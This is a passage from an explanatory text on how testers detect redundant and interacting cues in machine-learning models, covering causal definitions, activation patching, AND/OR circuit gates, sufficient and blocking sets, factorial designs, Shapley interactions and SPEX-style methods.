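When B accompanies A 95 percent of the time, A's average responsibility is 0.525, but removing A alone lowers the log-odds by an average of only 0.15. When B always accompanies A, the average drop is zero, while A's responsibility is still 1/2. However, the tester has to know that B exists to calculate responsibility.

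### Two rival tests

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed that a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the effect. Under the either-cue rule, A alone is a sufficient set, and removing A leaves that set empty, so A counts as a cause. B does too, for the same reason. Unlike Mackie, Wright allows a condition to be a cause even if another sufficient set lacks it.

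If cues can only be present or absent, B also passes under the gated rule, because an input that contains B gets the answer with or without A. B therefore counts as a cause even when it is an idle backup, but not if A can also be reversed. B alone is then not sufficient, because a reversed A would override it, and B is superfluous in a set that includes the fact that A supports the answer. As with Halpern's definition, allowing reversed cues distinguishes the gated rule from the either-cue rule.

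Wright's test can also miss a contributor. Dyrkolbotn applies it to a case where Jane contributes half a dose of poison and Julie a whole dose. Any sufficient set must include Julie's dose, which makes Jane's unnecessary, so Jane is not a cause under the test. A weak cue that adds to an already sufficient one would fail the test for the same reason.

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, gives a formal version of the test and conditions under which it agrees with Halpern and Pearl's definition. Those conditions hold in all the examples that Halpern and Pearl had considered.

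Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, reject contingencies. They suspend judgement about what happened until the equations leave the effect open, rather than imagining that the cause had been absent. They then put the candidate cause back and check whether the effect follows. With nothing known about either cue, the either-cue rule leaves the answer open, and adding A settles it, so A is a cause. By the same test, so is B. Billy's throw is not a cause, because it would settle the breaking only through a hit that never happened.

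Their analysis gives appealing results for both kinds of redundancy without requiring anyone to imagine an accurate throw that misses. The closest experiment a tester can run is to start with an input that lacks both cues and add one. But under the gated rule, adding B to such an input raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.953, exactly as adding A does. To rule out B, the tester would still have to look inside the network and find that the gate blocked B's evidence on the original input.

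### Does the choice of contingency do all the work?

Andreas and Günther mainly object that contingencies solve preemption but give the wrong answer in other cases. For example, a boulder comes loose and rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and is unhurt. Nobody would say that the boulder's coming loose caused the hiker to survive. But if we hold fixed that a boulder is rolling towards the hiker and suppose that it never came loose, the hiker would have had no warning, would not have ducked and would have been hit. Survival depends on the boulder's coming loose under this contingency, so all three versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition count its coming loose as a cause.

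Hitchcock called this reasoning correct but bizarre, because a boulder that never fell could not be rolling. His own earlier account has the same problem. Andreas and Günther reply that Billy's accurate rock could not have missed either. Anyone who accepts the assumption that Billy's rock missed, but rejects the assumption that a boulder rolled without falling, needs to explain how they differ.

Halpern responds by ranking possible situations by how normal they are and allowing a contingency only if its situation is at least as normal as what actually happened. A situation that breaks the structural equations ranks low, which excludes the contingency in the boulder example. But Billy's miss also breaks an equation, so the ranking seems to undermine the 2015 verdict on Suzy unless something else makes the miss acceptable. Andreas and Günther add that the boulder problem returns for the 2005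 version if the model includes a second boulder that stayed put. A situation in which the second boulder falls instead breaks no equation, and the hiker, who ducks only for the first boulder, would be hit.

Another case shows why some appeal to normality is hard to avoid. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, an assassin decides not to poison it, and the man survives. Survival requires either no poison or an antidote, so the equation has the same form as the either-cue rule and the case of two rocks breaking a window. Yet most people deny that the antidote caused the survival, while many accept that each rock caused the window to break. This difference in judgment must come from something other than the equations.

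The choice of variables can also change whether something counts as a cause. In the forest fire example, where either lightning or a match could start the fire, Halpern adds variables for whether the lightning alone, the match alone or both started it. If "match alone" is held at its actual value of false, there is no fire without the lightning. The 2015 version of the definition therefore counts the lightning as a cause by itself, rather than only part of one. Halpern regards this as a merit, because someone who includes the mechanism in the model presumably cares about it. He also says he knows of no convincing way to prove any definition right, and that one can at most show it is useful.

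The objection is serious for a philosopher who wants one correct answer to "Did A cause the answer?", because defensible choices of contingency lead to different answers. It is less serious for a tester, because the model gives the same probability to an input without B whether or not A counts as a cause. The tester can also prefer some contingencies to others without relying on intuitions about boulders. If the classifier will receive applications without pronouns, its behaviour on them matters. A combination that no applicant would send matters less, however much it reveals about the gate. A finding such as "The score depends on the name when there are no pronouns" states the contingency, and anyone with access to the classifier can check it.

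## Removing cues and adding them: necessary and sufficient sets

A tester can remove all the other cues so that they can't produce the answer in A's place. This is equivalent to adding A to a *neutral input*, one that gives the model no evidence for the answer, and checking whether the model then gives the answer. The result shows whether A is sufficient by itself. Removing A from the full input shows whether A is necessary when the other cues are present.

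Suppose an input contains two cues, A and B, and the tester records only whether the model gives a particular answer. One model gives it if either cue is present (an OR rule), and another gives it only if both are present (an AND rule).

| Rule | Remove A from the full input | Add A to the neutral input |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | Answer stays | Answer appears |
| A and B | Answer disappears | Still no answer |

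Removing one cue at a time misses redundant cues, because the remaining cue still produces the answer, while adding one cue at a time misses cues that work only together. These failures are symmetric because an OR rule for presence is an AND rule for absence. If a model gives the answer when at least one of two cues is present, it fails to give it only when both are absent.

Whether adding a cue reveals the model's reliance on it also depends on which output the tester records. In the earlier model with $L = 4(A + B) - 6$, the label follows the AND rule. Adding A to an input with neither cue raises the log-odds from −6 to −2 and the probability from 0.002 to 0.119. The label stays the same, but the change in log-odds shows that the model uses A. If the log-odds depended only on the weaker of the two cues, adding A alone would change none of these outputs.

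### Noising and denoising inside a network

The same asymmetry appears in *activation patching*, in which researchers run a model on two prompts and copy some of its internal activity from one run into the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". To find what makes the model answer "Rome", a researcher treats the Colosseum prompt as clean and the Louvre prompt as corrupted. *Noising* copies corrupted activity into the clean run to see what breaks the answer, much like removing a cue. *Denoising* copies clean activity into the corrupted run to see what restores the answer, much like adding a cue.

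If a component needs input from both of two others (an AND structure), noising either one has an effect, but denoising only one has none. If input from either is enough (an OR structure), denoising either one has an effect, but noising only one has none. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that AND structures can arise when a later attention head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures when heads work in parallel, as backup heads do.

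In another of their examples, an imaginary model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising finds both words, the head and the neuron, while denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the neuron is enough because its clean activity already reflects both words and the head's copying.

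Adding a pronoun to a text doesn't also add the applicant's name. If the two cues affect the model's output only when both are present, the tester has to add both to detect their effect.

### AND, OR and adder gates in GPT-2 small

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for these structures in a real model. They studied *circuits*, the subsets of a network's connections that carry out a task, and sorted the connections leading into a component by how they combine. In an AND gate the component needs all of the connections, in an OR gate any one is enough, and in an adder gate each contributes separately, as the cues do under the additive rule.

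| Gate | What noising recovers | What denoising recovers |
|---|---|---|
| AND | All connections | One or none |
| OR | One or none | All connections |
| Adder | All connections | All connections |

Noising can recover one connection of an OR gate or none, depending on the search method. A method that estimates each connection's effect with all the others intact finds none. A greedy search deletes connections one after another and doesn't restore the unimportant ones. Once only one connection of an OR gate is left, it becomes indispensable, so the search keeps it, and which one it keeps depends only on the order of deletion. A tester who deletes cues this way will likewise credit whichever redundant cue is tested last.

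Chen and colleagues confirmed this on a toy network with two attention heads that each output 1. For the OR gate, they passed the sum $x$ of the heads' outputs through

$$m(x) = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x)$$

which gives 0 when both heads are off and 1 when either or both are on. It levels off just as the either-cue rule does.

They then studied how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. They searched for one circuit by noising and another by denoising. They classified connections found only in the noising circuit as AND, those found only in the denoising circuit as OR, and those found in both as adders. For each receiving component, they removed one or two connections of the same type at random, 30 times, and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

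Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, whereas removing two adder connections did much more damage than removing one. Removing a single OR connection changed little, partly because a connection counted as OR only if the noising search had left it out. The sorting can also mislabel an OR connection as an adder. This happens when a greedy noising search keeps one connection of an OR gate, which places that connection in both circuits.

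A separate comparison gives better evidence that noising alone misses some components. On three language tasks, Chen and colleagues removed whole circuits from the network. Removing a circuit found with both interventions hurt performance more than removing one of the same size found by noising alone. This is the expected result if noising alone had missed backup components, which would remain in the network after the removal.

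The OR gates in the name task almost always joined components with the same function. For example, several *induction heads*, which continue patterns from earlier in the text, fed into one later head, and any one of them seemed to be enough. AND gates mostly joined components with different functions. An induction head needed input from both a head that detects repeated words and a head that carries information about the preceding word. If cues follow the same pattern, the most likely backup for a cue is another cue of the same feature, such as a pronoun that backs up a name. But these circuits came from one search method and one task, and a backup can also belong to a different feature, as in UrbanCars.

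Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is mainly theoretical. The circuits found with both interventions reproduced the model's output no better than those found by noising alone. This follows from their account, because one connection from each OR gate is enough to reproduce the output. A tester who looks for the smallest set of cues that reproduces an answer will leave out the backup cues for the same reason.

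The experiment also doesn't show how common OR gates are, because greedy search found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and adder connections, while a method that learns which connections to keep found far more adders. Adder gates contributed the most to the output, which is consistent with Mueller's caution about additive effects.

### Sufficient sets, blocking sets and a rule with three cues

Using both removal and addition works for two cues under an OR or an AND rule, because each catches what the other misses. It can fail under more complex rules. Suppose that a model gives its answer if the input contains either C or both A and B, and that all three cues are present.

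| Cue | Removed from the full input | Added to the neutral input |
|---|---|---|
| A | Answer stays | Still no answer |
| B | Answer stays | Still no answer |
| C | Answer stays | Answer appears |

Without C, the model's answer depends on both A and B. But removing any one of the three cues has no effect, and only C has an effect when added alone, so a tester who reads the table one cue at a time will wrongly conclude that the model uses C and ignores A and B.

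The solution is to consider sets of cues. A *sufficient set* fixes the answer when all its cues are present, whatever the other cues are. It is minimal if removing any one of its cues makes it insufficient. A *blocking set* changes the answer when all its cues are removed together, and it is minimal if removing only some of them doesn't. In the example, the minimal sufficient sets are {A, B} and {C}. The minimal blocking sets are {A, C} and {B, C}, because removing C disables one sufficient set and removing either A or B disables the other.

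The minimal sufficient sets determine the minimal blocking sets, and vice versa. A minimal blocking set contains at least one cue from every minimal sufficient set, and removing any of its cues would break this condition. If the minimal sufficient sets are {C} and {A, B}, a blocking set must contain C and either A or B, so the minimal blocking sets are {A, C} and {B, C}. Applying the same procedure to these two sets gives back {C} and {A, B}.

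A blocking set must include at least one cue from every sufficient set, because any sufficient set left intact still fixes the answer. Conversely, if the removed cues include at least one from every sufficient set, the remaining cues contain no sufficient set, so they can't guarantee the answer and some change to the removed cues will alter it.

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proved this duality for classifiers that a logical formula can represent, building on a 1980s result about diagnosing faults. In the paper's terms, a minimal sufficient set explains why the model made a prediction, and a minimal blocking set explains why it didn't make a different one.

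A cue therefore belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal blocking set, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states. So every cue that helps to determine an answer has an effect in some joint edit. To expose A's effect, the tester removes C and compares the results with and without A. Under Halpern's 2015 definition of causation, if the cues and the answer are the only variables, the minimal blocking sets are the causes of the answer. A, B and C are then each part of a cause, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because removing one other cue makes it decisive.

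With only three cues, a careful tester could have worked out from the table that the model uses A and B together. C is enough but not needed, so A and B must be enough without it, and neither is enough alone. The three single removals and three single additions, with the full and neutral inputs, cover all eight combinations of three cues.

With four cues, removing or adding one cue at a time doesn't always identify the rule. For example, it can't distinguish "(A and B) or (C and D)" from "any two of the four". Under both rules, removing any one cue from the full input leaves the answer in place, and adding any one cue to the neutral input fails to produce it. Only the six inputs with exactly two cues can distinguish the rules. Adding both A and C to the neutral input, for instance, produces the answer under "any two of the four" but not under the other rule.

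The sets also depend on the input. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, work through the same three-cue rule for an input in which only A is present, so the model withholds the answer. The minimal sufficient set for withholding it is the absence of B and C, and adding either one changes the result. Here, editing one cue at a time finds every cue that appears in a minimal set of either kind, and A appears in none.

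### When adding a cue destroys the answer

A sufficient set must produce the answer whatever the other cues are, so a tester who removes all the other cues has checked only one case. This is enough if extra cues never count against the answer. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, show that image classifiers break this condition. In one photograph of a ladybird, the classifier gave the right label when they masked all but a small set of pixels. When they restored a few more pixels, it changed the label to a young newt, although it labelled the whole photograph correctly.

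The duality can fail if a tester counts a set as sufficient because it produces the answer with everything else masked. Suppose the answer appears with A alone, disappears with A and B, and returns with A, B and C. Removing C from the full input then blocks the answer, even though A is still there and was enough by itself.

Removing one thing at a time can also make unnecessary things look necessary. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a circuit that outputs 1 if an odd number of its three components are 1. One component carries the correct value, and the other two carry copies of an irrelevant value, which cancel out. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, but removing both copies leaves it working. Two cues that cancel in this way would each look necessary when removed alone, although the model would give the same answer with both removed.

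### Finding several sufficient sets in one input

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, devised a practical search for sufficient sets. They look for *sufficient input subsets*, small parts of an input that keep the model's score at or above a threshold when everything else is masked. The search works as follows:

1. Mask the part of the input whose loss lowers the score least, and repeat until nothing is left.
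2. Restore the parts in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the score reaches the threshold. The restored parts form one subset.
3. Mask that subset permanently and repeat both steps on the rest, until the rest can no longer reach the threshold.

Suppose a model follows the rule "(A and B) or C" and all three cues are present. Removing any single cue leaves the answer unchanged, so the search may mask A first. It then masks B, which has no effect without A, and finally C. Restoring C brings back the answer, so {C} is one sufficient subset. The search then keeps C masked and finds that A and B produce the answer together but not separately, so {A, B} is another. If the search masks C first, it finds {A, B} before {C}.

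Starting from the full input matters because a search that began with the neutral input and added the most helpful cue at each step would find C, but there would be no reason to add A or B.

In one beer review, Carter and colleagues found three separate groups of words, each enough for a network to rate the aroma as positive. Because the groups share no words, an edit must alter at least one word in each group to change the rating, provided the other words don't interfere. Removing only one or two words would not change it. More generally, if an input contains $k$ sufficient sets that don't overlap, no edit to fewer than $k$ cues can change the answer.

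This is direct evidence of redundancy, because the tester has seen each group produce the answer without the others.

However, finding only one sufficient subset doesn't rule out redundancy. If a model needs any two of three cues, the search finds one pair and stops, because it reports only subsets that don't overlap and the remaining cue isn't enough by itself. The other two pairs are also sufficient, so removing any single cue leaves the answer unchanged.

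Requiring sets that don't overlap keeps the list short. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, allowed overlaps when they listed the circuits in a tiny network trained to tell whether two binary inputs differ. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and it contained 85 different circuits that each did the task perfectly.

Sufficient subsets can also show that two models rely on different cues. Carter and colleagues trained two kinds of network on the beer reviews and two on handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair performed about equally well, but the sufficient subsets for one were typically not sufficient for the other.

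Whether a set of cues is "enough" depends on whether it must preserve only the model's label or also its confidence. In a photograph that a classifier labelled "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6, Kelly and Chockler found a small set of pixels that still produced the label, but with a confidence of only 0.04. A set that also preserved the original confidence took up 82 percent of the image.

Logical methods are stricter in another way, because they require a set to fix the answer for every possible value of the other cues. Ignatiev and colleagues apply them to collections of decision trees and neural networks. Kelly and Chockler argue that these methods depend on assumptions that image classifiers don't meet, and use masking instead. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) also defines sufficient sets of pixels by masking the rest of the image.

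### Which input is neutral?

Removing one cue leaves the rest of the input unchanged, but adding one cue to a neutral input means replacing nearly everything else, so the result depends heavily on the replacement. Testers can use black pixels, blank text or average values, but none of these is neutral for every model. Hadad and colleagues report the same objection to setting a network's internal activity to zero, which may create a state that never occurred in training.

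Carter and colleagues masked each part of an input with its average value in the data rather than with zeros, which affected the predictions more. But an average can contain traces of the cues the tester wants to remove. For example, if A and B each appear in three-quarters of inputs, both have an average value of 0.75, and the model with $L = 4(A + B) - 6$ gives the neutral input log-odds of 0. Adding A raises the log-odds to 1 and the probability to 0.731, so A looks sufficient, but B is still present at 0.75 of its full value. With B set to 0, the probability is only 0.119.

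A different problem arises if the neutral input already gets the label being explained. A classifier that must choose between waterbirds and landbirds will give some label to a plain grey square. If that label is "landbird", adding cues to the square can't show which of them produce it. The search by Carter and colleagues returns no subset in this case. Removing cues doesn't help either, because the label stays the same even when all of them are gone. The tester would have to add evidence for a waterbird and see which landbird cues can outweigh it.

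The choice of neutral input also determines which components the test can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden in a prompt about which country a politician leads. Patching between the two prompts can find the components that distinguish the two people, but not those that recognise a question about political leaders, since both prompts activate these. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend trying a range of corrupted prompts.

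For text, an ordinary input that lacks the suspected cues is often a better starting point than a blank one. A tester could take a job application with no sign of the applicant's gender, add a woman's name to one copy and a man's to another, and compare the scores. This keeps the input realistic, but the tester has to recognise every cue to gender when choosing the application. If the tester overlooks a mention of a women's football club, that mention may already determine the score, in which case adding a name will not change it.

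## Choosing which combinations of cues to edit

To be sure how a model combines its cues, a tester can try every combination of cues present and absent, which statisticians call a *full factorial design*. Two cues require four inputs: both cues, A only, B only and neither. Each removal or addition of cues is a comparison between two of these inputs, so the four outputs are enough to calculate the effect of every such change.

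The outputs also show whether the effects of the cues add up. Let $f$ be whatever output the tester records. With B present, the effect of A is $f(\text{both}) - f(\text{B only})$. With B absent, it is $f(\text{A only}) - f(\text{neither})$. The *interaction* is the difference between these effects:

$$I = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{A only}) - f(\text{B only}) + f(\text{neither})$$

If cue A makes the same difference whether or not cue B is present, their interaction is zero. If A matters less when B is present, the interaction is negative, and removing both cues does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. Redundant cues produce this pattern. A positive interaction means that each cue matters more when the other is present.

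| Rule | Log-odds with both, A only, B only, neither | Interaction in log-odds | Interaction in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores A: $L = 3B$ | 3, 0, 3, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either cue is enough | 3, 3, 3, 0 | −3 | −0.453 |
| Additive: $L = 3A + 3B$ | 6, 3, 3, 0 | 0 | −0.408 |

The interaction distinguishes the model that ignores A from the either-cue model, which removing A from the full input could not do. Distinguishing the either-cue model from the gated model still requires a conflict edit.

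### Redundancy that comes from the scale

The additive model looks almost as redundant as the either-cue model when the interaction is measured in probability. Its interaction is then $0.998 - 0.953 - 0.953 + 0.5 = -0.408$. Its interaction in log-odds is zero, so the apparent redundancy comes entirely from the probability scale flattening near 1.

The probability scale can also make cues with additive effects seem to strengthen each other. In the earlier model with $L = 4(A + B) - 6$, the log-odds are 2 with both cues, −2 with either one and −6 with neither, so the interaction is again zero. The corresponding probabilities are 0.881, 0.119, 0.119 and 0.002, which give an interaction of +0.645. Both models add the evidence from the two cues, but their log-odds with neither cue differ, and that difference alone changes the sign of the interaction in probability.

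Log-odds are better for finding out how a model combines evidence, while probabilities are better for finding out how an edit would affect someone who depends on the output. Suppose an employer interviews everyone to whom the additive model gives a probability above 0.9. Applicants with either cue or both get an interview, and applicants with neither do not. The cues are redundant for that decision, even though the model adds them up. A tester can calculate the probabilities and decisions from the log-odds, so it makes sense to record the log-odds and convert them as needed.

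### What a single score per cue conceals

Many methods for explaining a model's output give each cue one score. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, describe cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a joint payoff among players, as the de facto standard for such scores. The best known is the *Shapley value*. It takes the difference between the output with all the cues and the output with none, and divides it among the cues. Each cue's share is its average effect over all the orders in which someone could add the cues one by one. With two cues there are two orders, so

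$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(\text{A only}) - f(\text{neither})\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[f(\text{both}) - f(\text{B only})\bigr]$$

For the either-cue rule in log-odds, this is half of 3 plus half of 0, or 1.5, for both A and B. A weak additive rule, $L = 1.5A + 1.5B$, gives the same values even though it has no redundancy.

| Rule | Shapley values of A and B | Loss when A is removed | Loss when both are removed | Interaction |
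|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores A | 0 and 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Either cue is enough | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Gated | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Weak additive | 1.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |

The Shapley values avoid the mistake of the null result because they give A a share whenever the either-cue model could have used it, and none in the model that ignores it. But they don't predict the effect of deleting A, which lowers the probability from 0.953 to 0.818 in the weak additive model and leaves it unchanged in the either-cue model. They also don't distinguish a cue that decided the answer from an unused backup, since both get the same score under the gated rule.

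A model can also use a cue whose Shapley value is zero. Suppose cue A raises the log-odds by 1 when cue B is absent and lowers them by 1 when B is present. The two effects cancel in the average, so A's Shapley value is 0.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give an example from film reviews, "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately assign positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails". But the positive sentiment comes from the two words together, so hiding only "never" leaves "fails" without the word that reverses it and turns the model's prediction negative.

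Scores for pairs and larger sets of cues can represent how the cues interact. With only two cues, the pair's score is their interaction. With more, the interaction of A and B can depend on which other cues are present, and the usual scores average over the possibilities. Suppose a model follows the rule "(A and B) or C", and let $f$ be 1 if the model gives its answer and 0 otherwise. Without C, the interaction of A and B is 1, because the model needs both. With C, it is 0, because C produces the answer anyway. The Shapley version of the score averages these to 0.5, which hides that C can make the pair unnecessary.

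### The number of combinations

The full factorial design has no such problem, but it soon becomes too expensive. The number of inputs doubles with every additional cue.

| Number of cues | Single removals | Pairs | Triples | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,576 |

A tester might be able to run a small classifier on a million inputs overnight, but may struggle to test even a thousand if they have to pay for each call to a large language model or rewrite every text by hand.

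Stopping at pairs requires fewer tests, but it can miss cues the model relies on. If any one of three cues is enough to produce the answer, removing one or two of them doesn't change it. With ten such cues, only removing all ten changes the answer.

### Removing everything first

The tester can instead start by removing all ten known cues at once. If the output doesn't change, and if adding a cue never pushes the model away from its answer, then no smaller removal would change the output either. This one edit therefore settles all 1,023 possible removals. In that case, either the model uses none of these cues, or something the tester didn't list is sustaining the answer.

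If removing all ten cues changes the output, the tester restores each cue separately, taking it out again before trying the next. If any single cue is enough to produce the original answer, each restoration brings that answer back. These twelve inputs, including the original, reveal a redundancy that removing nine or fewer cues would miss.

This method misses cues that work only in combination. If the model gives the answer when "(A and B) or C" holds, only C brings the answer back by itself. Leaving each restored cue in place helps if A and B are restored first, because the answer returns once both are present. But if C is restored first, the answer is already back, so A and B appear to have no effect.

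Another shortcut is to delete cues one after another without putting any of them back. As in Chen and colleagues' greedy search, the last redundant cue left then looks indispensable. A tester can repair this by going back over the deletions:

1. Delete cues one at a time, leaving each one out, until the answer changes.
2. Go back through the deleted cues and restore each in turn. If the answer is still missing, leave the cue in. If the answer returns, take the cue out again.
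3. The cues that are still missing at the end form a minimal blocking set.

Suppose a model follows the rule "(A and B) or C", and the tester deletes A, B and C in that order. The answer changes only when C is deleted. Restoring A doesn't bring back the original answer, so the tester leaves A in. Restoring B does, so the tester deletes B again, and the same happens with C. The result, {B, C}, correctly shows that when A is present, either B or C is enough to preserve the answer.

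For ten cues this takes at most 20 edits, but it finds only one blocking set, and A is not in it. If the tester had restored B before A, the result would have been {A, C}, and B would have looked irrelevant. Repeating the procedure in different orders may find more sets, but the tester cannot know when to stop. The procedure also assumes that adding a cue never destroys the answer, which is false for some image classifiers, as in Kelly and Chockler's ladybird example.

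### Testing a fraction of the combinations

A *fractional factorial design* tests a balanced selection of the combinations. For three cues, A, B and C, a tester could use four of the eight inputs, namely the one with all three cues and the three with a single cue. To estimate the effect of A, the tester subtracts the average output without A from the average output with it. This comparison seems fair because B and C are each present in half of the inputs on each side.

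Now suppose that the model ignores A, and that either B or C is enough for log-odds of 3. The two inputs with A give 3 and 0, and the two without it give 3 and 3. The estimated effect of A is

$$\frac{3 + 0}{2} - \frac{3 + 3}{2} = -1.5$$

The tester would conclude that A counts against the answer, although the model never uses A. This happens because B and C are either both present or both absent in the inputs with A, while the inputs without A contain exactly one of the two. The comparison therefore measures the effect of A plus the interaction of B and C. Statisticians call effects mixed in this way *aliased*.

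Aliasing can also hide a cue that the model uses. If A adds 1.5 to the log-odds in the same model, the inputs with A give 4.5 and 1.5, and those without it still give 3 and 3. Both averages are 3, so the estimated effect of A is zero.

Small fractional designs rely on interactions being small, so they are poorly suited to detecting redundancy, which is itself an interaction. Larger fractions are safer. With five cues, for example, a tester can use the 16 inputs that contain an odd number of cues. This design mixes each cue's effect only with the interaction among the other four, and each pair's interaction only with the interaction among the other three. This is enough to find pairs that back each other up, as long as three-cue interactions are small. That condition fails when any one of three cues is enough on its own, because their three-way interaction is then as large as the pairwise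 ones.

*Covering arrays*, which software engineers use to test combinations of settings, require only that every combination of values for any two cues appears in at least one input. Six inputs are enough for ten cues. One input contains none of the cues. Each cue appears in a different set of three of the other five inputs, and there are exactly ten such sets. Any two of these sets overlap and neither contains the other, so for every pair of cues there is an input with both, one with each alone and one with neither.

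If the model's answer depends on a particular pair of cues regardless of the other cues, some input in the array will reveal that dependence. But the array won't always identify the pair. The input without any cues removes all 45 pairs at once, so a changed answer there could be due to any of them, or to a larger set. Covering arrays can detect a dependence with few inputs, but identifying the cues responsible takes further edits.

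### Recovering a few large interactions from many words

A film review may have several hundred words, each of which could be a cue. Testing even just the pairs takes a lot of computation, since 300 words make 44,850 pairs. Methods for language models avoid testing every combination by assuming *sparsity*, meaning that only a few of the possible interactions are large.

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, uses aliasing on purpose. Kang and colleagues hide words in carefully designed patterns and record the model's output each time. The patterns mix the effects of all possible sets of words into a limited number of groups. If few effects are large, many groups contain only one large effect, whose size the method can read off directly. It then works in three stages:

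1. To find out which set of words produced the effect, it repeats the tests with certain words switched from hidden to shown or the reverse. The switch reverses the sign of every effect that involves an odd number of those words.
2. An error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, turns the pattern of reversals into a set of words.
3. The method compares three independent groupings and updates its estimates. Two large effects that share a group in one grouping will usually be apart in another.

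The method's measure of an effect is closely related to the interaction, $I$. For an input with just two cues, the method's coefficient for the pair is one quarter of $I$. Under the either-cue rule, that coefficient is −0.75 in log-odds.

SPEX can score interactions in inputs with about 1,000 words or other parts, while earlier methods could handle about 20. When parts of the input are hidden at random, the model's output varies, and Kang and colleagues judged SPEX by *faithfulness*, the share of that variation that a summary of the effects can predict. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20 percent more faithful than methods that score each part separately. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction it found was between exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

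It also found that when a model described a picture as a dog playing with a basketball, patches showing the dog and patches showing the ball had positive interactions, while patches showing different parts of the dog had negative ones. Kang and colleagues interpret the negative interactions as a sign that the parts of the dog provide redundant evidence.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ProxySPEX* that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model for an input with 100 parts and interactions among up to five of them. That is a small fraction of the 79 million such sets, but it is too many for a large model. Their method gives equally faithful results with about a tenth as many runs. It hides random selections of words, then trains a series of small decision trees to predict the language model's output from which words are visible. Each tree corrects the errors of the ones before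 it. The trees take little compute to run, and the method reads the interactions from them instead of from the language model.

The saving also depends on the assumption that a large interaction usually comes with large effects for the smaller sets inside it. Butler and colleagues tested this on 20 inputs from each of two tasks, one with film reviews and one with captioned images. They took the sets with the largest effects and removed one member from each. In more than 80 percent of cases, the smaller set also had one of the largest effects. The either-cue rule fits this pattern, because the coefficients for A, B and the pair are all −0.75. The pattern fails for a model that checks only whether the number of cues is odd or even, because the large set has an effect and its subsets have none. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that their trees do worse on such functions.

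The stand-in may also differ from the model it imitates. Thies and colleagues use a faster method to compute the interactions from the trees, then estimate how far the trees differ from the model and correct for the difference. Across 54 datasets, their method had lower errors than ProxySPEX. But the correction can make the estimates worse, because its own error grows quickly with the size of the interaction. They recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts. For larger inputs, the number of runs should greatly exceed $n^{k-1}$, where $n$ is the number of parts and $k$ is the size of the largest interaction. For three-word interactions in a 100-word input, that means far more than 10,000 runs.

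Several sources support the assumption that interactions are sparse. For example, *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) found that the vast majority of interactions in language models were close to zero. The assumption seems reasonable for redundancy among two or three cues, but it fails badly when many cues can replace each other.

Suppose that any one of ten words is enough for log-odds of 3. The 1,023 coefficients, one for each word and each combination of words, then all have the same size, 3/1,024, or about 0.003. The effects are therefore not sparse, and each is small enough to be mistaken for noise. They are this small because the output changes only when all ten words are hidden, and a random pattern that hides each word with a probability of one half hides all ten only once in 1,024 patterns.

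At the largest budget Butler and colleagues used, a 256-word review gets 16,384 random patterns, of which about 16 would hide all ten words. They calculated faithfulness from 1,000 test patterns per text, and only about one of those would hide all ten. A method can therefore get a high faithfulness score, predicting a model's output almost perfectly under random hiding, and still miss that ten words are redundant with each other.

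The tester can largely solve this problem by first picking how many words to show, with every number from none to all equally likely, and then picking which ones. The chance that ten particular words are all hidden rises from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 11, because many of the chosen patterns now hide most of the text. Thies and colleagues analyse this kind of sampling. Its drawback is that more of the texts have hardly any words left, which makes them unlike anything the model would be given in use.

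### How far pairs go: deleting genes in yeast

How much a tester gains from editing cues in pairs, and then in triples, depends on how many cues typically back each other up. Nobody can work that out in advance, but geneticists have answered much of the same question about genes in baker's yeast by experiment.

Yeast has about 6,000 genes. According to Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions*, only about 1,000 are essential, meaning that deleting any one of them kills the yeast. It survives the loss of any one of the other 5,000, although about 1,000 of those deletions slow its growth. *Inferring modulators of genetic interactions with epistatic nested effects models* takes this tolerance as evidence of extensive redundancy. But deleting a gene would also do no harm if the gene had no use under laboratory conditions.

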